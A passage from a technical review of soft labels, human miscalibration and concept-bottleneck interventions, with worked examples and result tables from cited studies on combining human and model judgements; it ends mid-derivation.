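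De Vries and Thierens distorted only the probability of the most likely class. In a two-class problem, overprediction then always strengthens the leading answer, as overextremity does, and never flips it by raising a probability of 0.40 to 0.69. That may be why these two shapes gave such similar results. The experiment doesn't cover a doctor who exaggerates the chance of disease whether or not disease is the likelier answer, and such a doctor would do more harm. It also can't rank the four shapes by damage because, as de Vries and Thierens warn, the same strength setting does not produce the same amount of noise for each shape.

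### When hard labels overtake soft ones

In a separate simulation, de Vries and Thierens compared noisy soft labels with clean hard ones. They drew points from two overlapping clusters and estimated the centre of one. With hard labels they averaged the points in that cluster, and with soft labels they averaged all the points, weighting each by its probability of belonging to it. Exact soft labels gave better estimates than hard labels at every sample size, especially with few samples or when one class was rare.

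They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels and left the hard labels clean. The noisy soft labels were now better only up to about 50 samples. After that, the clean hard labels were better, by a larger margin when the classes were unbalanced.

This noise was random, so we can learn little about miscalibrated annotators from the figure of 50. Errors that average zero should cancel out in a large sample, but de Vries and Thierens introduced a bias by cutting off values below 0 and above 1. A true probability of 0.01 then becomes 0.045 on average, because the noise can raise it much further than it can lower it. More data can't remove that bias, which probably explains why hard labels had the advantage in larger samples and why that advantage was bigger with rare classes.

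A simple calculation gives the break-even point for a steady bias in a single case. The average of $n$ independent hard labels that follow the true outcomes has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$. A soft label with a bias of $b$ has a squared error of $b^2$ however many copies there are. The two are equal when

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

At a true probability of 0.40, the overextreme label is off by 0.088, and matching its accuracy takes an average of about 31 hard labels. The overpredicted label is off by 0.285, and an average of three hard labels matches it. These hard labels must record actual outcomes, such as biopsy results. If annotators write the likelier answer each time, their average stays at 0, and adding more labels doesn't help.

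### Expert confidence in the hospital data

De Vries and Thierens also used the experts' real confidence ratings in their urine-culture dataset, keeping the 717 cultures with complete laboratory data. Experts who rated their confidence 6 or lower on the ten-point scale had discussed the case with a colleague until they agreed, so every final label had a confidence of at least 6.

The best soft-label ensembles equalled the best hard-label ensembles for three of the four base classifiers when scored against the experts' hard labels, and were slightly worse for the support vector machine. Most soft-label methods were clearly better when scored against the experts' soft labels. Soft labels gave no extra advantage in small samples, perhaps because the task was easy enough that training on 5% of the data worked almost as well as training on 80%.

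The improvement on soft labels shows that the models reproduced the experts' confidence, but not that the confidence was right. If the experts were overconfident, a model that copied them would still get a good score. Nobody had an independent record of which patients were infected, so the dataset can't be used to check whether the experts were overconfident.

### Soft labels from fewer people

There are two main ways to get a soft label from people. One is to ask many people for a hard label and use the proportion who chose each class. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as "frog", "truck" and "airplane". About 51 people labelled each of its 10,000 test images to produce the dataset CIFAR-10H. Networks fine-tuned on these proportions had the lowest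 cross-entropy on a fresh set of similar photographs.

The other way is to ask each person for probabilities. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, recruited 248 people to label 1,000 of the same images, most chosen because the CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed about them. About six people saw each image. Each person named the most probable class and gave its probability, could add a second class with its own probability, and ticked any classes that the image definitely did not show. The researchers spread any leftover probability evenly over the classes that remained possible and called the result CIFAR-10S.

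These labels reflect partly participants' own confidence and partly a forecast of other people's votes, because Collins and colleagues asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond. If someone put 100% on their chosen classes but hadn't ruled out all the rest, the researchers moved a small share to the remaining classes before training, using a setting of 0.1 that they tuned for model performance.

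They trained three kinds of network with human soft labels on 900 images and ordinary hard labels on about 6,100 others. Here are their results on 3,000 held-out images with CIFAR-10H labels, where lower is better:

| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.026 | 0.277 |
| Uniform labels | 1.599 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 people per image | 1.325 | 0.201 |
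| CIFAR-10S, about 6 people per image | 1.369 | 0.203 |

Training on probabilities stated by six people worked about as well as training on votes from 51. In a second set of runs, the researchers trained on one randomly chosen person's label at a time instead of the average. The stated probabilities, called CIFAR-10S, then did slightly better than the votes, with a cross-entropy of 1.281 against 1.293. The advantage was clearest with one annotator per image. On deliberately perturbed images, for example, the loss was 12.6 with one person's soft label and 19.2 with one person's hard label.

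But uniform labels, which carry no information about the image, improved calibration as much as the human labels did, and any softening of the targets might have had the same effect. The uniform labels did worse on cross-entropy, so people's judgements added information about which mistakes were reasonable.

Label smoothing softens labels without human input, by taking a little probability from the labelled class and spreading it evenly over all the classes. With 5% smoothing, Collins and colleagues got a lower calibration error on the same test than with CIFAR-10S (0.175 against 0.184), but a higher cross-entropy (1.368 against 1.281). *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that soft-label studies should include a systematic comparison with label smoothing, and that the case for paying for soft labels is incomplete without one.

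The stated probabilities may have added little. Collins and colleagues simulated annotators who could name their two most likely classes but give no probabilities, by splitting the probability equally between the two. Cross-entropy rose only from 1.287 to 1.300, and calibration error stayed at 0.180. They conclude that probabilities help, and most of their measures moved in that direction, but by less than the uncertainty in the results. If most of the benefit comes from naming a second class, miscalibrated probabilities will do less harm, and there is less reason to collect probabilities.

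CIFAR-10S used fewer annotators per image than CIFAR-10H but took more of their time in total. Six people at a median of 32 seconds each come to 192 seconds per image, while CIFAR-10H's 51 people at about 1.8 seconds each come to about 92. The CIFAR-10H figure excludes the training its annotators received. Asking only for the top class and its probability would reduce the six-person total to an estimated 77 seconds, with a cross-entropy of 1.320. The method therefore suits projects that can find only a few qualified annotators, such as specialist doctors, better than projects with a large crowd available.

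### Soft labels or corrected labels?

When researchers collect new annotations, they also correct some of the old labels. Suppose an image was originally labeled "1" but five of six new annotators choose "7". A model trained on the new soft label may perform better than one trained on the original label because the original was wrong, whether or not the annotators' doubt helped.

Pavlovic and colleagues separated these effects by adding a third condition, training on the new majority label as a hard label. Comparing results from the original label and the new majority label measures the benefit of correction, while comparing the hard majority label with the soft label measures the benefit of preserving uncertainty.

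They used their relabelled MNIST images and a synthetic set, in which a generative model blended pairs of digits and a classifier supplied the labels. The new annotators' majority label differed from the synthetic one for about 33% of the images. The next table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across three small networks tested against the new human labels.

| Test images | Gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft labels |
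|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, annotators split | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, annotators split | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

On the unanimous synthetic images, correction accounted for between 56% and 79% of the total gain. On MNIST, where the original labels were already reliable, almost all the gain came from the soft labels. The gain was small, and it was statistically significant only for the two more capable networks on images the annotators disagreed on. The MNIST test set had 457 images in all, so a gain of a few points on the disputed ones amounts to a handful of images.

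Correcting the test labels can also inflate results. On the MNIST images that annotators disagreed about, every model scored about three points higher against the corrected labels than against the original ones, regardless of which labels it was trained on.

This weakens earlier claims that rest on a comparison with a dataset's original hard labels, including part of the evidence from CIFAR-10. The gap between 2.026 and 1.369 in Collins and colleagues' results reflects both soft labels and new labels. Correction of the original labels might matter a good deal there, because participants' first choice matched the original label only about 84% of the time on these difficult images. The comparison between six people who gave probabilities and 51 who voted is less exposed to this problem, since both sets of labels came from new annotators.

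Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided the problem by making the hard and soft labels from the same annotations. They trained small classifiers on three datasets, covering inference between sentences, politeness and difficult CIFAR-10H images. Training on soft labels instead of hard ones raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and left it practically unchanged on the other two. KL divergence from the human labels fell by about 13%, 32% and 16% on the three datasets, which averages 20%, although the paper reports an average improvement of 32%.

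Pavlovic and colleagues likewise found that the larger benefit of soft labels was a closer match between models' uncertainty and people's. For their strongest network on the split MNIST images, KL divergence was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. Correcting the labels therefore accounts for about a third of this improvement, and keeping people's uncertainty in them accounts for the rest.

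The derivation predicts this result, because a model that minimises cross-entropy on human soft labels also minimises its KL divergence from them. As with the lesions, though, closely matching the annotators doesn't make the probabilities right.

### Is poor calibration a reason to collect only hard labels?

Concerned that people's probabilities might be unreliable, Pavlovic and colleagues avoided numbers and built their soft labels from "yes", "no" and "unsure" answers. It made little difference whether an "unsure" counted as much as a "yes" or half as much.

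Collecting only hard labels discards annotators' doubt, because an unsure annotator must choose one class and can't record the uncertainty. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that people's probability judgements are biased but don't consider this a sufficient reason to avoid collecting them.

Soft labels are closer than hard labels to annotators' true accuracy even when annotators are overconfident, which is the usual complaint about human judgement. Suppose annotators are right on 75% of the answers they give at 0.90 confidence. Their soft labels overstate the probability of being correct by 0.15, while hard labels, which count as 100% confidence, overstate it by 0.25. An overconfident report lies between the true accuracy and 1, so rounding it up to 1 can only increase the error.

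Underconfidence can make soft labels worse than hard ones. If an annotator is right on every item but reports 0.60 each time, soft labels will train the model to be less certain than the task justifies, while hard labels would be exactly right. In general, the hard label is closer to the truth when accuracy is above the midpoint between stated confidence and 1. For answers given at 0.60, that means an accuracy above 80%. On the easy patient profiles in Oskamp's study, judges were right 87% of the time at a mean confidence of 83%. Their accuracy was below the midpoint of 91.5%, so even these underconfident judges would have given better soft labels than hard ones on average.

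The four simulated shapes can't produce this exception. At strengths up to 0.3, every distorted soft label is closer to the true probability than the same annotator's hard label would be, except when the true probability is exactly 0 or 1, where the two labels are equal. De Vries and Thierens therefore tested soft labels under favourable conditions. A harder test would use annotators who report 0.60 on items that leave no real doubt.

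There are better reasons to use hard labels than people's poor calibration. Hard labels are quick to collect, and a project that needs only the most likely class may gain little from more detailed labels, as two of the three datasets in Singh and colleagues' study suggest. If several people label each item, their disagreement provides a soft label without anyone stating a probability, although it doesn't capture their doubt when they are all unsure but choose the same label.

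A project that keeps only the majority label can't easily recover how uncertain its annotators were. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the error from fitting temperature scaling to majority labels grows as annotators disagree more. It's safer to store the confidence ratings and individual votes, even if the first model doesn't use them, because the project can recalibrate them before training a later model. *Don't waste a single annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds soft labels from such data, including annotators' confidence, second choices and disagreements.

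Some projects can take class labels from one source and estimates of uncertainty from another. In *Improving Uncertainty Estimation with Confidence-Aware Training Data*, Korchagin and colleagues (2025) took hard labels for 3,139 blood-typing images from medical records and asked six experts how likely each image was to be misclassified. They report that using both made their model's uncertainty estimates twice as good as those of the best earlier method. Because the records supply the blood type, the experts mainly need to show which images are easy to misread, and they can do that well even if their confidence is consistently too high.

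## Correcting a model with uncertain human input

When a model trains on thousands of labels, one annotator's mistake has little effect. But when one person corrects a single value at prediction time, a mistake can change the model's answer for that patient or photograph.

### How a person's entry reaches the answer

Much of the research on such corrections uses concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which predict in two steps. The first network, g, takes an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and predicts a probability for each of several human-readable concepts, such as "lung lesion" or "fracture". The second network, f, is usually much smaller and computes the final answer, ŷ = f(ĉ), from only these probabilities, ĉ = g(x). In a concept intervention, a person replaces a predicted value in ĉ with their own, and the system runs f again without retraining either network.

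A concept embedding model (CEM) passes more information between the two steps. For each concept it computes one list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the predicted probability. If a person enters 0.3, the mix becomes 30% "present" and 70% "absent". Because both lists come from the image, they can carry details that no named concept covers.

Take a hypothetical CBM with two concepts. The first, c₁, is a lung lesion, which counts towards a disease. The second, c₂, is a calcium deposit, which counts against it. The second step computes

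$$\text{score} = 4c_1 - 3c_2 - 0.5$$

and turns the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The model predicts c₁ = 0.55 and c₂ = 0.30, so the score is 0.8 and the probability of disease is 69%.

A radiologist looks at the scan and is 70% sure that there is no lesion. She should enter 0.30, her probability that there is one, and the result falls to 45%. An overconfident colleague with the same evidence feels certain and enters 0, which gives 20%. The table's last two columns show the logarithmic loss used for training in the previous section.

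| Value of c₁ | Score | Probability of disease | Loss if disease is present | Loss if disease is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (model's prediction) | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 0.30 (honest entry) | −0.2 | 45% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0 (overconfident entry) | −1.4 | 20% | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| 1 (lesion confirmed) | 2.6 | 93% | 0.07 | 2.67 |

If there is in fact a lesion, the correct entry was 1, which would have given a result of 93%. A doctor using the one-in-three treatment threshold from the previous section would still treat this patient after the honest entry, but not after the overconfident one.

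Suppose radiologists with this evidence are right 70% of the time, and the second step is accurate when given the true value of c₁. The disease is then present in 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 93%, or about 42% of such cases. The average loss is 0.68 with the honest entry, 0.81 with the overconfident one and 0.84 with no intervention, so even the overconfident correction is slightly better than none. But if the radiologists are right less than about 68% of the time, entering 0 is worse than not intervening. At 60% accuracy, for example, the loss is 0.91 with an entry of 0, 0.78 with no intervention and 0.70 with an honest entry of 0.40.

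Some CBMs pass on the raw score behind each concept instead of its probability, so a probability of exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite score. As Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, developers avoid this by entering the 5th or 95th percentile of that concept's scores. A person's claim of certainty then has about as much influence as one of the model's own more extreme predictions.

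### Simulated doubt

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins and colleagues tested what happens when the person correcting the model is unsure. They started with simulated people and a dataset they call UMNIST, built from MNIST digits. Each example has ten images of zeros and ones. The concepts are whether each image is a one, and the final answer is the number of ones.

The parameter δ controls the amount of uncertainty. The concept value is a random number between 1 − δ and 1 for a one, and between 0 and δ for a zero. The researchers also blended each image with one of the opposite digit in the same proportion, so a one with a value of 0.7 looks 70% like a one and 30% like a zero. They applied the same smoothing to CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with 14 labels, where the model had to predict "no finding" from the other 13.

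When CBMs and CEMs were trained on concept values with no uncertainty, replacing randomly chosen concepts with uncertain ones made interventions much less effective, even at low levels of uncertainty. The CEMs' performance dropped especially sharply at δ = 0.6.

The simulated people in the milder conditions are underconfident, though. At δ = 0.4, each 1 becomes a value of at least 0.6 and each 0 becomes a value of at most 0.4, so rounding every entry would give a perfect correction. Measured against the original digits, these people are always right, but their mean confidence is only 0.80. If a model added up the ten entries, it would answer about 8 when all ten images were ones. The experiment therefore tests hesitant but correct input, and we can't infer from it how much damage overconfident people would do.

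### Why honest doubt can lower accuracy

*How sure is sure?* (Sarah Collins, 2023), a news article about the study, reports that performance "degraded rapidly when machines were replaced with humans". Even perfectly calibrated people can cause this drop if the model has trained only on values that express complete certainty, because that training does little to determine how the second step responds to intermediate values.

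For example, suppose a single concept c decides the answer, so the right probability is simply c. Here are two possible versions of the second step:

| Entry for c | Version A, score 10c − 5 | Version B, score 14c − 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 35% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The two versions behave almost identically when c is 0 or 1, so training on certain values gives little reason to prefer either. If a calibrated person is 60% sure that the concept is present, the result should be 60%. Version A gives 73%, and version B gives 35% and so picks the less likely answer. Version B would be right 40% of the time if she entered 0.6 and 60% of the time if she rounded it to 1. This error comes from the model, since her confidence is perfectly calibrated, so a fall in accuracy after uncertain entries is not enough to show that people are miscalibrated.

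Accuracy can also fall when nobody makes a mistake. A model's predicted concept value may carry other information about the image, which Almudévar and colleagues call leakage. If the second step has learned to use it, replacing the value removes that information. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts. Some models were trained on concepts that other AI models had chosen or labelled. For one such CBM, entering the true value of every concept lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the CBMs' own predictions to 0 or 1 and entering those lowered accuracy by a similar amount, even though no concept switched between present and absent.

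Collins and colleagues found a related problem when they trained their models with only half of the UMNIST concepts. Interventions lowered the CBM's accuracy, and uncertainty lowered it further. CEMs were safer in this setting.

### Training with uncertain concepts

If a model struggles with intermediate values because it hasn't trained on them, developers can try adding them to the training data. Collins and colleagues trained CEMs on UMNIST at several levels of δ and tested them after replacing half of the concepts. When the test entries had a δ of 0.4 or 0.6, CEMs trained at 0.2 or 0.4 did better than those trained without uncertainty. The level of uncertainty in training didn't have to match the level in testing, which matters because developers rarely know in advance how unsure their users will be.

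Too much softness was harmful, and the researchers describe a "sweet spot" between too little and too much. How they built the dataset helps explain this. At δ = 0.8, a one can have any value from 0.2 to 1 and a zero any value from 0 to 0.8, so a value between 0.2 and 0.8 could represent either digit. At δ = 1, the concept values are random numbers, so the model can't learn anything from them.

Soft concept labels are very different from wrong ones. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped a random share of the yes-or-no concept labels used to train CBMs. On CUB, a standard dataset of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, flipping 40% of the concept labels reduced accuracy from 74.3% to 4.0%. Correcting every concept at prediction time raised accuracy only to 53.1%, while the same correction raised a model trained on clean labels to 99.8%.

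They also entered deliberately wrong corrections to imitate expert error. The models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few mistakes, but those trained on flipped labels lost much more. Annotators who are unsure but must answer yes or no will get some concepts wrong, so recording their doubt during training might also make a model less fragile when people correct it later. Neither study tested this directly.

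### Turning "probably" into a number

Many datasets record confidence as words. The original CUB annotators described each bird using 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape, and marked their answer for each group as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A concept-based model needs a probability, but nobody knows what probability the annotators meant by each word.

Collins and colleagues tried several numerical values for "probably" and entered them as corrections into CEMs trained on concept labels with no uncertainty. The choice of value sometimes changed accuracy dramatically, although the annotators' answers stayed the same. A developer can therefore introduce miscalibration that the annotators never had. If annotators are right 90% of the time when they say "probably", coding the word as 0.7 makes them look underconfident, and coding it as 1 makes them look overconfident.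 Checking a sample of "probably" answers and using the share that are right would be better than relying on intuition.

A single word also doesn't show which options the annotator was unsure about. Someone who calls a bill "probably" dagger-shaped may be certain that it isn't rounded and unsure only whether it is dagger-shaped or pointed. Collins and colleagues call this narrow uncertainty, as opposed to broad uncertainty over every option in the group.

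Suppose an annotator describes a wing as "probably yellow", where yellow is one of ten possible colours and "probably" means 0.7. Under the broad reading, yellow gets 0.7 and each of the other nine colours gets 0.3, for a total of 3.4. Under a narrow reading, yellow might get 0.7, orange 0.3 and the rest 0. The broad reading substantially reduced the benefit of interventions in some tests. Collins and colleagues suggest that it smoothed the answers too much, making the annotators seem less confident than they were.

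Interventions worked much better when the researchers pooled all the annotations for a species than when they used one annotator's answers for one photograph. This may not mean that groups are better at correcting a model, because if every photograph of a species gets the same concept values, those values nearly identify the species. They also describe parts of the bird that are not visible in the photograph. Training on the pooled soft labels helped models handle the noisier answers of individuals, and moderate softness again worked best.

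CheXpert has real uncertainty annotations too, and recording uncertainty was useful there. When the researchers entered "uncertain" as 0, the model couldn't distinguish it from a definite "no". Interventions worked better when "uncertain" was given a value above 0. The value used in training made hardly any difference, partly because only 5% of the annotations are marked uncertain. It's unclear whose uncertainty the annotations express, because some of it may have come from the process of extracting the labels.

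### CUB-S: probabilities from real people

To avoid guessing what words mean, Collins and colleagues asked people for probabilities. They recruited 89 participants through Prolific, and each described two birds on all 28 attribute groups. For each group, participants selected the options they considered plausible and dragged a bar for each to show its probability. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 soft annotations. The researchers' models consistently got about half of the photographs wrong.

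Most participants were reasonably well calibrated by expected calibration error, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The low errors are weaker evidence of good calibration than they seem, because participants gave many correct zeros to rare options such as purple. Someone who correctly gives zero to twelve of fifteen colours and is off by 30 percentage points on the other three is off by only six points on average. Each participant also saw only two birds, so an individual's score depends heavily on which photographs they got.

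On average, participants understated small probabilities and overstated large ones. This pattern, called overextremity, resembles the overconfidence found in quizzes but may have a simpler cause. The most common entries were 0 and 100, and Collins and colleagues suspect that participants were saving effort. Every option they didn't select got 0, and it was easy to round a likely option up to 100. Entries also peaked at 50, the interface's default value, so a participant who left a bar there may not have believed that the chance was even.

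Collins and colleagues say they can't tell whether the poor calibration came from their interface or is unavoidable in crowdsourcing. Their reference labels may also have made participants look less accurate than they were. They scored each participant against the original CUB annotations, averaged over all birds of the same species. These averages are less noisy than individual answers, but the researchers stress that they are not definitive. If a bird's tail is hidden, an honest participant spreads the probability over several shapes, and may be marked wrong for not matching the species' usual tail. The researchers did find real mistakes when they checked annotations by hand, so the reference labels don't explain all of the measured error.

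People's answers also contained information that a standard CUB model can't use. Developers usually cut the dataset's roughly 300 yes-or-no concepts to 112, and participants put substantial probability on some of the removed concepts.

### Entries that help and entries that harm

Collins and colleagues then used the CUB-S probabilities to correct CEMs. They compared making corrections in random order with a method they call Skyline, which tries every remaining human entry at each step and keeps the one that gives the true species the highest probability. No real system could do this, because it requires knowing the true species, but it gives a rough estimate of the best that corrections could achieve.

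Accuracy rose quickly under Skyline, then fell once only less helpful entries remained. Upperpart colour, which participants often answered differently, was often among the last. Training on the older CUB uncertainty labels reduced the drop in accuracy but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers show examples of entries that corrected the model's prediction of a species, and of others that made a correct prediction wrong. In the lung model above, the same entry can do either. An entry of 0 lowers the predicted probability of disease from 69% to 20%, which corrects the prediction if the patient is healthy but makes it wrong if the patient has the disease.

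*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested corrections on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, by strengthening the concepts that the dataset's labels marked as present. This fixed 41.08% of the wrong answers but made 2.67% of the right ones wrong. For every 100 photographs, the model gained about 7.5 correct answers and lost about 2.2. These corrections came from stored labels, so people with misplaced confidence could do worse.

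### Tests with fallible people

Most recent studies still assume a perfect corrector. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, replaces predicted concepts with their true values, and *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates a person by adding a concept taken from the correct class. *LogicCBMs* (2025) and *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) intervene only on examples that the model got wrong, so these tests can't detect corrections that would make a right answer wrong.

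*ReCBM* (2026) makes a similar assumption but tests a different kind of correction. Its model attaches an uncertainty value to each concept. The experimenters introduced wrong concept predictions with low uncertainty and correct ones with high uncertainty, then changed only the uncertainty values, raising them for the wrong predictions and lowering them for the correct ones. Both the concept predictions and the final answers improved. A person could therefore help just by indicating which predictions to distrust, but the simulated person in this test always knew which predictions were wrong.

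Skirzyński and colleagues, in contrast, compared perfect corrections with those of a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time and those of a large language model with similar average accuracy. These results are for a standard CBM whose concepts were the ones that determined the robots' type. Its accuracy without corrections was 84.5%.

| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect corrector | 80% accurate expert | Language model |
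|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The expert was most useful when correcting a single concept. Further corrections probably replaced too many values that the model already had right. The system also enters the simulated expert's answers as certain, so it treats an expert who is right 80% of the time as always right. A person who was overconfident by 20 percentage points would introduce the same error. Skirzyński and colleagues did not test whether entering 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0 would have preserved more of the gain.

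A corrector's usefulness depends on which concepts it gets wrong, not just on its average accuracy. Over two sets of concepts, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) used the uncertainty labels in CUB to simulate people who make mistakes, and let the model defer individual concepts to them. Deferring gave no advantage in identifying species. The simulation follows the method of Collins and colleagues, so this result may depend on the number assigned to "probably".

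In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested how real users behave when they see a model's predictions and decide for themselves what to change, which simulated experts can't show. Users could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's answer update. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes. Of these, 44 switched a concept between present and absent, and only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The concepts mostly became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not. Doctors who intervened were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't, 78.0%, a difference far too small to be meaningful with twelve people.

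In a second experiment, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts described the cards on the table. About half of them could make corrections. Corrections tended to help when the model misidentified some of the cards and to hurt when it identified them almost perfectly, which left few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones.

Nearly half of the doctors' changes and about two-thirds of the players' were intermediate values or repeated adjustments of the same concept. Some of these people were unsure, while others were moving the slider to see how the model would react. Furby and colleagues can't fully tell the two apart, and they didn't ask for confidence separately, so the slider positions can't be used to measure calibration.

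## Combining human and machine judgement, and deciding who decides

In a concept intervention, the person supplies one input and the model computes the answer. In many other systems, the person and the model can each answer the whole question. A rule can merge their answers, a routing component can assign each case to one of them, or the person can look at the model's answer and decide whether to override it. Each method works only with a good estimate of how likely the person is to be right.

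### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a radiologist and a model each judge whether a scan belongs to class A or class B. Write h for the radiologist's report, m for the model's output and y for the true class. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y\mid h,m)\;\propto\;P(h\mid y,m)\,P(y\mid m)$$

The next step assumes that the two make independent errors given the true class. Among scans that really belong to A, for example, the model's output must carry no information about what the radiologist will report. Then P(h | y, m) reduces to P(h | y), which is proportional to P(y | h)/P(y), so

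$$P(y\mid h,m)\;\propto\;\frac{P(y\mid h)\,P(y\mid m)}{P(y)}$$

With two classes it is easier to work in odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B. The combined odds are the person's odds times the model's odds, divided by the odds of A in the population. The division is necessary because both judgements already allow for how common A is. If 10% of scans belong to A, and the radiologist and the model each give a scan a 50% probability of being A, the evidence behind each judgement has raised the odds from 1/9 to 1. The combined odds are 9, a probability of 90%.

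When the two classes are equally common, the division can be skipped. Suppose the radiologist reports A with 95% confidence, but is right only 75% of the time when she reports that level of confidence. A calibrated model gives B a probability of 90%.

| Radiologist's probability for A | Her odds for A | Model's odds for A | Product | Combined probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (stated) | 19 | 1/9 | 2.11 | 68% |
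| 75% (true) | 3 | 1/9 | 0.33 | 25% |

The pair chooses A if it takes her report at face value. With the correct figure, it chooses B, which would be right in 75 of 100 cases like this one.

For two equally common classes, the product exceeds 1 exactly when the person is more confident than the model, so the rule amounts to choosing the answer of whichever is more confident. Overconfidence therefore changes the pair's choice only when the model's confidence lies between the person's true accuracy and her stated confidence, here between 75% and 95%. If the model had given B 97%, the pair would have chosen B with or without her overconfidence, but the combined estimate for A would have been 37% instead of the correct 8%.

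Underconfidence causes the opposite error, giving the human's judgement too little weight. If the radiologist reports A with 70% confidence but is right 95% of the time at that level, combining the report with the same model's prediction under the face-value rule gives A a probability of 21%, when the correct figure is 68%.

### Using a person's record instead of their confidence

One way round the problem is to leave stated confidence out. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, take only a hard label from the person, because people find it difficult to give calibrated confidence and because asking for it takes time. They get the weight of that label from past answers. A confusion matrix φ records, for each true class j, how often the person answers i. If the person answers i on a new image, the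 combined probability of class j is

$$P(y=j\mid h=i,m)=\frac{\varphi_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\,m_k}$$

where m_j is the model's probability for class j after temperature scaling. In one of their examples, a person labels a photograph of a bear "dog". The model gives "bear" 0.86 before temperature scaling and 0.78 after it, and the combination gives "bear" 0.74. The person's mistake lowers the probability only a little, because the model was fairly sure.

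A confusion matrix for ten classes has 100 entries, so estimating it normally takes a lot of labelled data. Kerrigan and colleagues first assume that the person is about as accurate as the model was on its training data, then adjust this estimate as the person's answers come in. With this starting point, ten labelled images were enough for the person and model together to outperform either alone.

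They tested the method on the CIFAR-10H votes and on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs in sixteen classes that its creators distorted with noise. For each image they drew one crowd worker's label at random, and they used 70% of the images to fit the combination and 30% to test it. These are the error rates for one network on each dataset:

| Dataset | Person alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
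| CIFAR-10H | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The human and model together were also better calibrated than the model alone. On CIFAR-10H, with ten labelled images, combining the same network with the human labels reduced ECE from 1.95% to 1.25%.

The labels came from many workers, so the matrix describes an average worker rather than any particular one. A hospital that wanted to weight one radiologist's answers would need a record of her own answers, and the experiment doesn't show how well ten of them would work for this.

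Kerrigan and colleagues also varied the model's confidence without changing its answers. As the model became more overconfident, the pair's error rate approached the model's own, and as it became more underconfident, the pair's error rate approached the person's. In both cases the pair lost most of the benefit of combining their judgements. The combination rule treats both inputs alike, so if a person's stated confidence were used in it, her overconfidence should likewise pull the pair's error rate towards her own.

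The confusion matrix avoids this, but it gives every "A" from the same person the same weight. Suppose a radiologist is right 95% of the time on the half of her cases where she feels sure and 65% of the time on the rest, or 80% overall. The model gives B a 90% probability, and she answers A. Combining the two using her overall accuracy gives A a 31% probability, so B is chosen. But the probability of A should be 68% if she felt sure and 17% if she didn't, so choosing B is a mistake when she felt sure. Her stated confidence could have separated these cases even if it were badly calibrated.

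Kerrigan and colleagues' results show the value of the model's case-by-case confidence. When they replaced the model's probabilities with its hard labels and fitted a second confusion matrix for the model, the combination failed to outperform its human and model members on CIFAR-10H and needed many labelled images to do so on ImageNet-16H.

### When both make the same mistakes

The same research group later included human confidence. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model of image classification that accounts for correlated errors and for differences in how people and algorithms express confidence. It can therefore give a hesitant answer less weight than a confident one, which a confusion matrix can't do, but it has more parameters to estimate. The paper's main theoretical result is a set of conditions under which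 a person paired with a model does better than several people or several models. Byun and Wilder (2026) point out in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that this analysis assumes the parameters are already known, and a team with a new model or annotator won't know them.

A simple case shows why correlation matters. Suppose the person and the model receive equally reliable evidence with bell-shaped errors, the errors have a correlation of ρ, and both classes are equally common. The correct combination is then

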